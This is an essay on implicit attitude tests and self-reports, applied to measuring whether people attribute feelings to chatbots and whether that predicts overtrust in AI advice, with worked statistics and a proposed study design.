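In his December 2025 response on Replication Index, *Is the Implicit Association Test Too Big To Fail?*, Schimmack argues that the "implicit attitude" in this model is mostly whatever two nearly identical IATs have in common. Evaluative priming correlated with the modelled attitude at only about 0.08, and the affect misattribution procedure at 0.25. The model also left out any source of error shared by the two IATs. When Schimmack allowed for one, along with two other overlaps between similar measures, a model with a single attitude fitted the data very well.

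Replication Index's *Willful Incompetence* (2025) also argues that if the standard IAT measured bias better than the affect misattribution procedure, it should predict biased behaviour better. The IAT's correlations with the four tasks were 0.03, 0.14, 0.05 and 0.11, while those of the affect misattribution procedure were 0.06, 0.19, 0.04 and 0.12.

Schimmack's criticism of the published factor is persuasive, but his alternatives depend on assumptions too. In one, he treats the IAT and the affect misattribution procedure as equally valid and finds that implicit and explicit attitudes correlate at 0.74 (95% interval 0.56 to 0.92). The interval excludes 1, so even this model leaves room for some difference between implicit and explicit attitudes. The disagreement about behaviour is smaller, since nobody disputes that the effect of 0.16 is modest. That effect is also for an idealised factor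 from which the model has removed much of the noise, so a single person's IAT score would predict less.

### The case for asking people

In their 2024 article, Corneille and Gawronski conclude that self-reports are usually the better choice. They reject six supposed advantages of implicit measures, which Kara-Yakoubian (2025), in *Self-report measures outperform implicit tools in assessing thoughts and feelings*, summarises:

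| Supposed advantage of implicit measures | Corneille and Gawronski's answer |
|---|---|
| Context and the wish to look good distort them less | Context affects both kinds of measure, and scores can shift when an experimenter stresses unprejudiced responses |
| They detect unconscious thoughts and feelings | People can predict their scores fairly well |
| They are better for studying automatic processes | Fast self-reports and suitable statistical models can separate automatic from controlled responses |
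| Their results are more robust | They are as changeable as self-reports |
| They are better at detecting simple associations | Self-reports can do this more reliably with suitable models |
| They reveal bias in whole societies | Averaged self-reports show similar patterns and often predict better |

Toffalini's *Self-report è Meglio delle Misure Implicite?* quotes their observation that regional averages from the two kinds of measure can correlate at up to 0.94, a level at which both give researchers almost the same information.

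Corneille and Gawronski also say that self-report is more reliable than implicit measures, better at predicting both deliberate and spontaneous behaviour, and more flexible. It is more flexible because researchers can use a questionnaire to ask about ideas too complicated to reduce to two categories and a pair of response keys. For example, they can easily ask whether people agree with "I don't think it has feelings, but I'd rather not find out I was wrong", which would be very hard to put in an IAT.

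In *The Great Implicit Bias Bamboozle*, the psychologist Michael Inzlicht doubts that the field can recover from this critique. He gives it extra weight because Gawronski helped develop one of the most influential theories of implicit attitudes. Corneille and Gawronski are more restrained, and their reply to Moreau limits the argument to tests such as the IAT rather than every task that uses response times.

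### When an implicit measure might still help

Gawronski also co-wrote the best defence of these tests, with Brownstein and Madva. They agree with critics that the tests do not reveal stable, unconscious attitudes. They think a score reflects whatever a situation has brought to mind, which a person can usually notice. On this view, a test on Monday should predict Friday's behaviour poorly, because different things will be on the person's mind by then, but better predict what she does a few minutes later in the same setting.

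They also expect implicit measures to best predict quick, unplanned behaviour, and questionnaires to best predict considered decisions. Meta-analyses that compare different studies mostly don't show this pattern. Gawronski and colleagues blame the way behaviour is measured. Researchers often record a spontaneous behaviour, such as how far away someone sits, only once, but average several observations of deliberate behaviour. A single observation is noisy, so nothing predicts it well. The expected pattern does appear in studies that compare both kinds of behaviour directly, and in studies that test the same behaviour with and without a distracting second task.

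This explanation is plausible, and a researcher can check it by recording spontaneous behaviour many times. But it seems to conflict with Gawronski's later conclusion that self-reports also predict spontaneous behaviour better than implicit measures do. Both can be right if the older studies show how well a well-matched implicit measure can perform and the later conclusion describes how such measures usually perform.

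Schimmack's figures also suggest that the scores are partly stable over years. More than 3,000 medical students took a race IAT three times over six years. Their first and last scores correlated at 0.40, no lower than the correlations between sittings closer together. But the scores correlated only at about 0.20 with the students' ratings of how warmly they felt, so the stable part could have been partly a habit of sorting rather than an attitude.

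Gawronski and colleagues cite research in which scores on implicit measures became about as stable as a lasting trait when the pictures showed a meaningful context. An IAT about chatbots might therefore give more stable scores if its screenshots showed a particular situation, such as a user insulting the chatbot, instead of a logo.

### From racial prejudice to AI minds

Researchers who want to call an attitude towards chatbots unconscious should first ask users to predict their scores, and should use more than one test. They will also need large samples, because a study needs about 780 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.10. Most studies of how people perceive robots' minds have recruited far fewer.

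Users' behaviour towards a chatbot is easier to measure than racial discrimination, which is often rare or hidden. A user may accept or reject dozens of a chatbot's suggestions in an afternoon, so researchers can average many observations and avoid the problem that Gawronski and colleagues describe. If an IAT still didn't predict these choices, its defenders could not blame a noisy measure of behaviour.

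Stigma is the clearest difference. Few people want to admit to racial prejudice, and psychologists adopted implicit measures partly to get around this. A user who thinks her chatbot has feelings risks seeming gullible, but most people would not think she had done anything wrong. Goedderz and Hahn (2024), in *Awareness and Calibration*, compared IATs about foods, where the stigma is weaker, with IATs about social groups. People predicted the pattern of their own scores about equally well for both. But they tended to predict "mild" for social-group scores that they would have called "moderate" or "strong" for foods. They seem to have known about their biases but described them in milder terms.

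If beliefs about chatbots are more like tastes in food, users should be fairly candid about them, and embarrassment should distort questionnaire answers less than it does in research on race. That would weaken the original reason for preferring an IAT. This is an inference from studies of liking, and nobody appears to have asked users to predict their scores on an IAT about machines' minds.

Implicit measures may also be more useful for chatbots than for foods because people have eaten apples all their lives, but many have used chatbots for only a few years and are still forming opinions about them. They also get conflicting information. For example, a companion app may display a notice that it is not sentient while its chatbot tells the user that it missed her. The notice could make her less likely to say that the chatbot has feelings, while the conversation strengthens her implicit association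 between the two. When Kurdi, Melnikoff and Morris made participants' explicit and implicit evaluations diverge in a similar way, people often mispredicted their own implicit scores.

Researchers could test this by having new users spend a month with either a warm or a neutral chatbot, with or without the notice. The users would then rate the chatbot's feelings, predict their scores on an IAT about those feelings, and take the test. If only users of the warm chatbot with the notice scored higher than they had predicted, the conflict between the notice and the conversation would be a likely cause.

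## When self-report and implicit measures disagree, how can a study tell why?

Suppose a user says that ChatGPT is not conscious, but responds faster on an IAT when chatbots share a key with words about consciousness. Peters treats this mismatch as a sign that an implicit attitude may contradict the user's sincere denial. The results could also differ because one score is mostly noise, because the two tasks or their topics differ, or because the user was too embarrassed to answer honestly. A researcher can test each explanation, but must first identify the kind of disagreement.

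### Rankings and levels

Two measures disagree about rankings if the users who rate ChatGPT's feelings highest are not the ones with the highest IAT scores, so that the correlation between the measures is low. They disagree about levels if users seem to attribute a lot of feeling to ChatGPT on one measure and little on the other. Either can happen without the other. For example, if every user understated her opinion by 20 points, the average rating would be 20 points too low, but the correlation between ratings and IAT scores would not change.

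To test the claim that people see more of a mind in chatbots than they admit, a researcher would have to compare the levels of self-report ratings and D scores, which have no common unit. Blanton and Jaccard (2006), in *Arbitrary Metrics in Psychology*, call a scale arbitrary when nobody knows where a given score puts a person on the underlying dimension. They imagine a perfectly accurate measure of height on which an object scores 8,400. We can't tell how tall the object is until we learn that a newborn scores 8,060, a reader's father 8,240 and a one-storey house 8,800.

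Even a D score of 0, which means that a person was equally fast with both pairings, does not necessarily show equal association. Blanton and Jaccard point out that the words for one category may be more extreme than those for the other, or the examples of one group more typical. If "ChatGPT" is a more typical example of a chatbot than "DuckDuckGo" is of a search engine, a user who thinks neither kind of system has feelings might still score 0.15.

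Psychologists have drawn large conclusions from the zero point of implicit measures. African Americans say on questionnaires that they prefer their own group, but their average score on the race IAT is close to zero. Some researchers inferred that many African Americans have unconsciously absorbed negative attitudes towards their own group. Schimmack and Howard examined this inference with several implicit measures and argue, in *The Race Implicit Association Test is Biased*, that the test is at fault. In *Toward a Meaningful Metric of Implicit Prejudice*, Blanton, Jaccard and colleagues (2015) object to changing laws and workplace rules on the grounds that most Americans' IAT scores seem to show prejudice.

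Blanton and Jaccard suggest finding a measure's neutral point by observing what people choose. If people rate two music CDs and then take one home, those who like both equally should take each about half the time. If the even split occurs among people who rated the first CD one point higher, a one-point difference is neutral. Greenwald, Sriram and Nosek rejected their criticism of the IAT's zero point and called the demand to link scores to a person's "true score" problematic. Researchers who only want to know whether two measures rank people alike can ignore the dispute, since a correlation does not depend on where zero is.

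### Noise

Random error changes a person's score on one measure for reasons that have nothing to do with the other measure, so it weakens the correlation between them. Psychologists call this attenuation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

Suppose users' ratings and their implicit associations really correlate at 0.60. If the questionnaire has a reliability of 0.80 and the IAT 0.50, the researcher will observe only

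0.60 × √(0.80 × 0.50) ≈ 0.38.

A researcher who knows the reliabilities of both measures can correct the observed correlation of 0.38 for measurement error, which gives 0.60. If noise explained the whole disagreement, the corrected correlation would be close to 1, so something else must explain the rest.

The correction increases the uncertainty as well as the correlation. With 100 people, the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.38 runs from about 0.20 to 0.54 before correction and from about 0.31 to 0.85 after it. In *Individual differences in the perception of biological motion and fragmented figures*, a study of two visual tasks, the correction almost exactly doubled the correlations, but none became statistically significant.

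The answer also depends on which reliability the researcher uses. If the researcher uses the IAT's internal consistency of 0.80 instead of its retest correlation of 0.50, the corrected correlation is 0.48. The retest correlation suits claims about lasting attitudes, but it can overcorrect if people took both measures on the same day, because a passing mood may have shifted both scores together. *Understanding and Using the Brief Implicit Association Test* makes a similar point about height and weight. Precise instruments give the most accurate correlation between the two, provided that nothing irrelevant affects both. If some people wore thick-soled boots for both measurements, the correlation could be too high however precise the instruments were.

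It is safer to reduce the noise than to correct for it. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the amount of testing needed to raise a measure's reliability from r to R:

k = R(1 − r) / (r(1 − R)) = (0.80 × 0.50) / (0.50 × 0.20) = 4

Raising the IAT's reliability from 0.50 to 0.80 therefore takes four six-minute tests, on different days, instead of one. The correlation with the questionnaire should then rise from 0.38 to 0.60 × √(0.80 × 0.80) = 0.48. Better scoring might reduce the testing needed. *On the Death of Implicit Association Tests (IATs)* mentions a scoring model that raised retest reliability from 0.80 to 0.90, which would otherwise take more than twice as much testing. But 0.80 is already unusually high for an IAT.

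### Mismatched tasks

Two measures can disagree even when neither is noisy, because people do different things in each. *Same same, but different* found no consistent relation between people's questionnaire answers and their scores on three tasks that measure biases in attention and thinking. Its explanations include that the scores are unreliable and that the tasks record performance, while questionnaires record people's reflections on it. A study with only one task and one questionnaire cannot separate these causes.

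Payne, Burkley and Stokes (2008), in *Why Do Implicit and Explicit Attitude Tests Diverge?*, found a way to tell why the two kinds of measure disagree. They made an implicit and an explicit test that were almost identical, so that the two had high "structural fit", their term for the similarity between two tests' formats. Both tests used the affect misattribution procedure. Participants saw a Black or White man's face for a tenth of a second, then a blank screen, then a Chinese character for another tenth of a second.

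In the indirect version, participants rated how pleasant the character was. People tend to like a character more if they have just seen a picture they like. The researchers warned participants about this and told them to ignore the faces, so any influence that remained should have been unintentional. In the direct version, participants ignored the character and rated the face on the same four-point scale. They also filled in two ordinary questionnaires about race, which asked how much they agreed with statements on topics such as integration.

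| Measures | Both direct? | Similar tasks? | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two questionnaires | Yes | Yes | 0.68 |
| Direct and indirect picture ratings | No | Yes | 0.64 |
| Questionnaires and direct picture ratings | Yes | No | 0.25 and 0.26 |
| Questionnaires and indirect picture ratings | No | No | 0.25 and 0.24 |

Tasks correlated strongly when they were similar and weakly when they were dissimilar, regardless of whether both were direct. If the researchers had used only the questionnaires and the indirect task, they would have found correlations of about 0.25 and might have inferred that people have separate implicit and explicit attitudes.

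Only 75 students took part, so the figures are rough. The 95% interval around 0.64 runs from 0.49 to 0.77. A second experiment, with 48 students, added the names of racial groups and gave a similar pattern. Indirect ratings of the names correlated at 0.65 with direct ratings of the names, but at only 0.39 with direct ratings of faces.

Similar tasks might also correlate because of response habits that have nothing to do with race. To check this, Payne and colleagues had 66 students do the direct and indirect versions with faces and again with pictures of beer and water. Direct and indirect ratings correlated at 0.44 for race and 0.41 for drinks. If the format alone had produced this agreement, race ratings should also have correlated with drink ratings, but they did not do so significantly, even in the same version of the task.

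Researchers have seldom used this method. Béna, Melnikoff and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Dissociation Hypotheses with a Structural fit Approach*, knew of no earlier study that had used it to retest a reported split between implicit and explicit attitudes. They retested a split that Melnikoff had proposed. In the original experiments, planning to do something good or bad to a target changed how people evaluated that target. After the plan ended, the change disappeared from scores on the indirect task but persisted in ordinary ratings. When Béna and colleagues replaced the ratings with the direct version of the task, the change disappeared from those scores too, which counted against the split.

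A high correlation between matched direct and indirect tasks would be weaker evidence if participants knowingly let the pictures guide their answers in the indirect task, because it would then be another direct test. FORRT's catalogue of replications, in its entry *Intention Invention and the Affect Misattribution Procedure*, lists a 2022 study in which scores depended strongly on whether people were aware of the pictures' influence. Kurdi, Melnikoff and colleagues (2023) defend the procedure with seven experiments on 2,350 people in *The Affect Misattribution Procedure (AMP) Measures Evaluations without Intention or Awareness*. Because these findings conflict, a study of chatbots should include a second implicit measure.

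Payne and colleagues warn against comparing average ratings between the two versions, even though the tasks are matched. People rate fairly neutral characters in one and human faces in the other, so a rating of 1.5 need not mean the same thing in both.

### Different targets

A questionnaire about AI in general and an IAT about a user's own chatbot can disagree even when her beliefs are consistent, because they measure attitudes to different things. Payne and colleagues give an older example, in which people's attitude to good health predicts how often they jog poorly, and less well than their attitude to jogging does.

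The measures may also disagree because they cover different mental capacities. In *Computer anthropomorphisation in a socio-economic dilemma*, people played an economic game against a human, a computer and a roulette wheel. They rated the computer higher than the roulette wheel for agency, which includes thinking, but no higher for experience, which includes feeling. A timed test that uses words for thinking could therefore find a difference between the two machines when a questionnaire about feeling did not.

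A questionnaire and an implicit measure can cover different beliefs, and the questionnaire's title may not show this. The "perceived anthropomorphism" scale in *Exploring the Effects of Chatbot Anthropomorphism and Human Empathy* (2025) has seven statements, including ones about the agent having intentions, free will and beliefs. Only one mentions emotions, so a participant could average high on the scale without scoring high on an IAT about feelings.

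A researcher can test whether different targets explain a disagreement by measuring several targets with each method. Suppose an IAT about users' own chatbots correlates at 0.45 with ratings of those chatbots but at 0.15 with ratings of AI in general. A researcher who had asked only about AI in general would have seen a disagreement that came mostly from the choice of question. Also asking users how much they like their chatbots would show whether the IAT correlates more strongly with liking.

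### Guarded answers

Embarrassment lowers the correlation between direct and indirect ratings only if some people hold back more than others. Payne and colleagues tried to vary embarrassment in a fourth experiment, with 71 students. They asked some students for their honest opinions of the faces, even if these were not "politically correct", and reminded the others to watch for racial bias in themselves. The correlation was 0.71 in the first group and 0.31 in the second.

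The reminder moved students' direct ratings towards neutral, whether they favoured White or Black faces on the indirect task. Because the two groups shifted in opposite directions, the average ratings hardly changed, and a researcher who looked only at averages would have missed the effect.

Later attempts to repeat the experiment have given conflicting results. FORRT's *Why do implicit and explicit attitude tests diverge?* lists one successful replication, from 2015. In *Many Labs 5*, Ebersole and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment with 1,103 people at four universities in the United States and four in Italy. They found no effect in Italy and a reversed effect in the United States, where the two kinds of rating agreed better under pressure. These results also weaken the case for the matched tasks, because Payne and colleagues had used the fourth experiment to show that people can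 control their direct ratings more than their indirect ones.

A paragraph of instructions may be too weak to change how candid people are. A chatbot study could instead have half the users type their answers anonymously and the other half give them to an interviewer on a video call. If embarrassment affects their answers, users on the call should attribute less feeling to their chatbots, and their answers should agree less with their implicit scores.

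People can fake implicit scores too. *On the Death of Implicit Association Tests (IATs)* reports that they do this on IATs by slowing down, speeding up, or making more or fewer errors. A determined user could therefore hide her opinion on both measures, and the researcher would see no disagreement between them.

### Two attitudes in one person

If none of this explains the disagreement, the user may have two attitudes. *On the relationship between mind perception and social support of chatbots* describes people who automatically treat chatbots as having minds while consciously recognising that chatbots don't have human-like minds.

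A user can also have a high self-report rating and a low implicit score. *The roles of cognitive dissonance and normative reasoning* argues that people do not always anthropomorphise by default, and sometimes start by distinguishing sharply between living agents and machines. A user might have no automatic tendency to see feelings in a chatbot but come to believe it has them after reading a philosopher's argument. A researcher who looks only for hidden beliefs would miss her, even though her scores would also be evidence of two attitudes.

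A striking demonstration that people can hold conflicting implicit and explicit attitudes toward the same person did not replicate. In 2006, Rydell and colleagues described someone's good behavior to participants while briefly flashing negative words. Participants rated the person positively, but their IAT scores for that person were negative. *Of Two Minds* reports two attempts to repeat this with 593 people in four countries, which gave overwhelming evidence against the split. The experiments by Kurdi, Melnikoff and Morris did separate implicit from explicit evaluations in other ways, so a split seems possible, but a researcher should not assume one.

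Statistical evidence that implicit and explicit attitudes are distinct comes from studies that measure both on several topics, using several methods. *A Multitrait-Multimethod Validation of the Implicit Association Test* used questionnaires and IATs to measure 287 people's attitudes on up to seven topics. A model with two related attitudes per topic, one implicit and one explicit, fitted the data better than a model with only one.

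Schimmack objects to this kind of evidence on his blog, Replication Index. A study of personality can measure every trait by every method, for example by asking students, their mothers and their fathers about the same five traits. Researchers can't do this with implicit and explicit attitudes, because they assume that only implicit measures detect implicit attitudes and only questionnaires detect explicit ones. An apparent second attitude may therefore be something that the implicit tasks have in common.

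### A study of chatbot users

Bar-Anan and Vianello, in *A multi-method multi-trait test of the dual-attitude perspective*, used data from 24,015 people, with seven indirect measures and at least three self-reports on each of three topics. A study of chatbots could manage with far fewer measures if it matched them carefully. Each user would complete four, all comparing her own chatbot with a search engine:

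| Material | Indirect measure | Direct measure |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures | See a screenshot, then guess whether an unfamiliar character stands for something that can feel | See the same sequence, but judge whether the thing in the screenshot can feel |
| Words | IAT with names and words such as "lonely" and "numb" | Rate the same names on the same words |

The picture tasks are the closest match. The usual affect misattribution procedure measures liking, so the researcher would first have to show that this version measures whether people think something can feel. For example, participants should guess "can feel" more often after a photograph of a dog than after one of a brick. They must also be unable to read the characters, which is why Payne and colleagues excluded three students from one experiment.

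Users would repeat all four measures for liking and also rate AI in general. Half would give their direct answers anonymously and half to an interviewer. Everyone would return weekly for three more sessions. Before the last session, users would predict their own implicit scores, with a small reward for accuracy.

A latent-variable model could then combine the results. It treats each score as a mixture of an attitude, the task's effect, and noise. It estimates the attitude from what scores on different tasks have in common, and the task's effect from what one task's scores for feeling and liking have in common. The researcher would fit one version with a single attitude towards the chatbot's feelings and another with separate implicit and explicit attitudes. According to Replication Index, the main dispute about Bar-Anan and Vianello's data is over how to model the tasks' effects, so the researcher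 should specify both versions before seeing the results.

The model also needs data on behaviour outside the tests. At the last session, the researcher could give each user £10 and a list of insults to type either to her own chatbot or into the search engine. Choosing the search engine would cost her £2. Neither program would show a reply, so she could not be paying just to avoid seeing one. The researcher could also ask permission to examine her ordinary chats and measure the share of messages in which she treats the chatbot as having a mind. Yan and colleagues use a share because conversations differ in length.

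Beliefs about minds can affect choices like this. In *Anti Robot Speciesism* (2025), people watched a video arguing either that robots could have a conscious mind or that they could not. Those who saw the first video believed more strongly that robots could have a conscious mind (an average of 6.36 compared with 3.02) and more often chose a pro-robot organisation to receive a donation. They also expected to feel more comfortable around robots, so they may have chosen that organisation because they liked robots more. In the chatbot study, the liking measures would help separate the effect of liking from that of beliefs about minds.

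The implicit scores might predict the choice only weakly. The figure of about 780 people for detecting a correlation of 0.10 assumes an 80% chance of success and the usual 5% threshold:

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) / 0.1003)² + 3 ≈ 780.

The 1.96 comes from the significance threshold, the 0.84 comes from the 80% chance, and 0.1003 is the correlation after a standard transformation. If 40% of users dropped out before the fourth session, the researcher would have to recruit 1,300.

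These 780 people are enough only if the *observed* correlation is 0.10. If the true correlation is 0.10 and the measures have reliabilities of 0.80 and 0.50, the observed one will be about 0.06, and the study will need about 1,960 people. Averaging four IATs per person reduces this to about 1,220 people but requires nearly 4,900 tests in total. Testing more people once is therefore a more efficient way to find out whether a weak relation exists. Repeated sessions are still worthwhile because they separate noise from other causes of disagreement and give a better estimate of each user's score.

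### Reading the results

| Explanation | Result that would favour it | Result that would leave it undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | The correlation rises over four sessions as predicted, and is close to 1 after correction | The corrected correlation has an interval from 0.4 to 1 |
| Mismatched tasks | The two picture tasks agree closely, but the IAT and the word ratings do not | The picture tasks agree just as well when one is about feeling and the other about liking |
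| Different targets | Implicit scores match ratings of the user's own chatbot but not of AI in general | Users rate their own chatbot and AI in general almost identically |
| Guarded answers | Anonymous users attribute more feeling to their chatbots, and their ratings match their implicit scores better | Implicit scores differ between the anonymous and interviewed groups as well |
| Two attitudes | Matched tasks still disagree among anonymous users, and implicit scores predict who pays among users with the same explicit attitude | Implicit scores form a separate factor but predict nothing outside the tests |

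The disagreement could have several causes at once. Suppose IAT scores and word ratings correlate at 0.20 in the first session and at 0.27 when the researcher averages all four sessions. Noise then accounts for a little of the disagreement. If the averaged picture tasks correlate at 0.60, mismatched tasks probably account for much more. If that correlation is 0.66 among anonymous users, embarrassment may account for some as well. Assuming the averaged picture tasks each have a reliability of 0.90, the corrected correlation among 390 anonymous users is 0.73, with an interval from about 0.67 to 0.79. That is clearly below 1, so these users may have two attitudes, or the indirect task may measure something besides attitudes.

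The £2 choice could help decide between these explanations. The researcher should use the model's estimates of users' explicit attitudes instead of their raw ratings, because any second measure can improve a prediction based on a noisy questionnaire. If users with the same estimated explicit attitude and the same liking for their chatbots were more likely to pay when their implicit scores were high, a habit of switching slowly between rules would be a poor explanation.

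Even then, users might be aware of their implicit attitude. Those who correctly predicted that they would score high probably are, though some may have based their prediction on a guess about what most people score. The best candidates for an unconscious belief would be users who said that their chatbots feel nothing and predicted low scores, but scored high in all four sessions and still paid the £2. The researcher would then have to ask them why they paid, and test whether the reasons they gave were the real ones.

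The study could also help show which D score is neutral if some users made the choice without payment. Suppose users with a D score of about 0.20 typed the insults to the chatbot half the time, while those with higher scores mostly typed them to the search engine. The neutral point would then be near 0.20 instead of 0, and a user with a score of 0.10 would no longer seem to be hiding a belief in her chatbot's feelings. But D is relative, so a neutral score would show only that users treat the chatbot and the search engine alike.

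## Does attributing a mind to an AI predict overtrust or deference?

Peters worries that people who believe a chatbot is conscious may overestimate its abilities and trust it too much. Researchers have tested such claims mostly by asking people how much they trust an AI system, and less often by observing whether they follow its advice. These two methods can produce different results. It also matters whether people believe the system can reason or believe it can feel.

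### Scoring trust, reliance and overtrust

*Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* separates trust as a perception (how trustworthy the system seems), as an intention (how willing someone is to rely on it) and as behaviour (whether they do rely on it). These can differ. For example, a user can say that she trusts ChatGPT but ignore its answer, or say that she distrusts it but copy the answer because she is late for a meeting.

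Researchers usually use a questionnaire to measure how much people feel they trust a system. In *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, participants rated a system from 1 to 7 on 12 items, and their trust score was the mean. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* describes a shorter scale with one item each on predictability, dependability, faith and trust. Many researchers who adopted this scale used only the item on trust.

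A researcher can measure reliance by having people answer a question, showing them the system's answer, and letting them change their own. Suppose Maya and Tom each answer 40 questions, and the system disagrees with each of them on 16. Each question has two possible answers, so either the person or the system is right whenever they disagree. Maya and Tom are each right on 8 of their 16, and the system is right on the other 8.

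| | Maya | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Switches when the system is right | 8 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Switches when the system is wrong | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Reliance (all switches ÷ all disagreements) | 50% | 50% |
| Wrong advice taken against a correct first answer | 0% | 50% |
| Change in correct answers | +8 | 0 |

Maya and Tom rely on the system equally, and both defer to it each time they switch answers. But Tom switches from a correct answer to a wrong one four times, while Maya never does. A researcher who recorded only their reliance would miss this difference.

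Even taking wrong advice does not always show overtrust. If a system answers 95 out of 100 questions correctly and a user would answer 60 correctly on her own, she will get more right by always following it. She may give up some correct answers for wrong ones, but she will still finish with 95 correct. Whether a user overtrusts a system therefore also depends on what she could have known about its accuracy.

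### Ratings of consciousness and decisions to switch

Colombatto and colleagues ran the most direct test of Peters's worry. Their 410 participants each answered 40 questions about countries' populations and could change their answers after seeing advice supposedly from ChatGPT. Participants also rated ChatGPT's consciousness and other mental capacities, and said how much they trusted its advice on the task and in general.

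| Correlation with | Switching to ChatGPT's answer | Stated trust on the task | Stated trust in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness rating | −0.10 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| Switching to ChatGPT's answer | – | 0.58 | 0.41 |

People who rated ChatGPT as more conscious said they trusted it more in general, but they did not take its advice more often. The correlation between consciousness ratings and advice-taking was slightly negative (−0.10), but too small and uncertain to show that attributing consciousness makes people resist advice. There was strong evidence against a positive correlation, since the data were about 50 times as likely if there was no correlation as if there was a positive one.

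The difference between what people said and what they did could come from how they use rating scales. Some people choose high numbers for almost everything, which would make ratings of consciousness and trust correlate without affecting decisions about Colombia and Germany. Or perhaps people who think ChatGPT is conscious trust its intentions without necessarily trusting its knowledge of geography. Colombatto and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Kulms and Kopp, in which making an agent more human-like affected people's stated trust more than their behaviour.

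Ratings of other mental capacities predicted switching better. People who rated ChatGPT's intelligence higher took its advice more often. The researchers' main model predicts that, among people who attribute almost no feeling to ChatGPT, someone who rates its intelligence at 80 will switch about 12 percentage points more often than someone who rates it at 40.

People who attributed more feeling to ChatGPT took its advice less often. The researchers suggest that people may see an emotional AI as volatile or biased, but there are two other possible explanations. People who often used social AI applications such as Replika rated ChatGPT as more conscious and also took less advice, so they may differ from other people in some way that explains both. Careless respondents could also contribute, because someone who clicked at random would rate ChatGPT about 50 out of 100 for guilt and resentment,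 when the average rating for feelings was only 12. The researchers excluded 82 people who failed attention checks, which should have removed most careless respondents.

These results help explain why consciousness ratings predicted behaviour so poorly. The ratings rose with both attributed intelligence and attributed feeling, which were related to advice-taking in opposite directions, so the two relationships partly cancelled out.

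Taking ChatGPT's advice might also have changed how intelligent people rated it, since someone who has just followed it may prefer to think it is clever. Average intelligence ratings were about the same whether people did the population task first (60) or the ratings first (58). But the averages could be this close even if people who followed ChatGPT raised their ratings, as long as people who ignored it lowered theirs.

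### Why this is mostly a study of reliance

The researchers scored how often people switched answers when ChatGPT disagreed, as in the reliance row for Maya and Tom. They did not report switches to wrong answers separately, but their published averages allow a rough estimate.

ChatGPT's supposed answer contradicted the participant's on 38.57% of questions, or about 15 out of 40. Because the advice and people's first answers were almost equally accurate, the participant was right in about half of these disagreements. Participants switched in 58.3% of them, which is 22.49% of all questions, and their accuracy rose by 0.38 percentage points. Let *x* be the percentage of questions on which they switched from wrong to right, and *y* the percentage on which they switched from right to wrong. If people kept their answers whenever ChatGPT agreed with them, then

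x + y = 22.49

x − y = 0.38

so *x* ≈ 11.4 and *y* ≈ 11.1. Each kind of switch was possible on about 19% of questions. Participants therefore took correct advice about 60% of the time and wrong advice about 57% of the time.

Participants could barely tell good advice from bad. They had little chance to learn, because the task did not tell them whether ChatGPT's answers were correct, and they took its advice slightly more often in the second half than in the first. They also had a sensible reason to follow the advice, since they did not know it came from other people, and the real ChatGPT would presumably do much better than 62% at comparing the populations of large countries. They relied on the advice more than its accuracy warranted, but not clearly more than was reasonable given the evidence they had.

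Since people took right and wrong advice at nearly the same rate, those who switched most often probably also took the most wrong advice. Attributed intelligence may therefore predict taking wrong advice in this task too. The raw data are public, so another researcher could check this. But each person had only about eight questions on which they had been right and the advice was wrong, so each person's measured rate of taking wrong advice would have a margin of error of about 35 percentage points.

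Because participants got no feedback, the experiment could also have missed one way mind attribution might cause overtrust. Colombatto and colleagues cite research by de Visser and colleagues in which people were slower to lose trust in human-like agents after seeing them make mistakes. Someone who attributes a mind to a chatbot might follow its advice no more than anyone else at first, but keep following it for longer after it starts to get things wrong.

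Colombatto and colleagues note that they measured consciousness attributions with a single self-report question, and suggest that implicit behavioural markers may reveal more nuanced attitudes. Random error in the answers could not explain the result by itself. If the question had a reliability of 0.75, correcting for error would only change the correlation from −0.10 to about −0.12, so an implicit measure would have to detect something the question misses. The best place to look would be among the 43% of participants who gave ChatGPT the lowest possible rating. They all have the same score, but some might, like the user with the spreadsheet, still feel guilty about insulting it.

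### A car called Iris

A correlation between ratings and advice-taking can't show that one causes the other, so other researchers have changed how human an AI seems and measured the effect on trust.

In an influential 2014 experiment, reported in *The Mind in the Machine*, Waytz, Heafner and Epley put 100 people in a driving simulator. One group drove an ordinary car, and a second had a car that could control its own steering and speed. A third group had the same self-driving car, but with a name (Iris), a gender and a recorded human voice. The voice gave roughly the same explanations that the experimenter gave the second group.

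People rated Iris as having more of a mind than the nameless self-driving car. The four questions asked how smart the car was and how well it could feel what was happening around it, anticipate events and plan a route. These questions mostly measure agency, and even the one about feeling was about sensing traffic, so the experiment provides little evidence on whether people trust a machine more if they think it has emotions.

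Participants' stated trust was higher for both self-driving cars than for the ordinary car, but did not differ significantly between the two. The two self-driving cars did differ on a measure that Waytz and colleagues called behavioural. On the second drive, another vehicle pulled out and hit the participant's car. The researchers measured how much each person's heart rate rose, and had students watch videos and rate how startled the person looked. People with Iris stayed calmer than those in the other self-driving car, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation.

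Staying calm in a crash may be a sign of trust, but it is not reliance, because the driver had no decision to make. A familiar voice could also calm drivers without making them think the car is more competent. People in the self-driving car without the voice were not significantly calmer than people driving an ordinary car, although they said they trusted their car much more. Time spent looking away from the road would have been a better measure of overtrust, but it was less than 3% of the drive in both self-driving cars, too little to reveal a difference.

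Waytz and colleagues also found that perceived mind statistically explained the effect of the type of car on overall trust. But their analysis included the ordinary car, which people rated as having much less of a mind and trusted much less. Much of the link between perceived mind and trust could therefore come from the difference between a car that drives itself and one that doesn't.

### What people say about warm and competent chatbots

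Later experiments with language models have mostly measured stated trust. In *Believing Anthropomorphism*, Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues (2024) had 2,165 Americans aged 18 to 90 use a simulated language model. It answered either in text alone or in speech and text, and called itself either "I" or "the system". People saw the model as more human-like and rated its information as more accurate when they also heard a voice. Using "I" raised accuracy ratings and lowered risk ratings in only one context.

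In *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models*, Cohn, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared 1,530 participants from four generations. The voice again raised both anthropomorphism and perceived accuracy, while the use of "I" had no general effect. Participants aged 18 to 26 anthropomorphised the system less than older participants, trusted it less and rated its answers as less accurate. This pattern could suggest that seeing a mind in a system leads people to trust it, but general scepticism about AI would also lower all three ratings.

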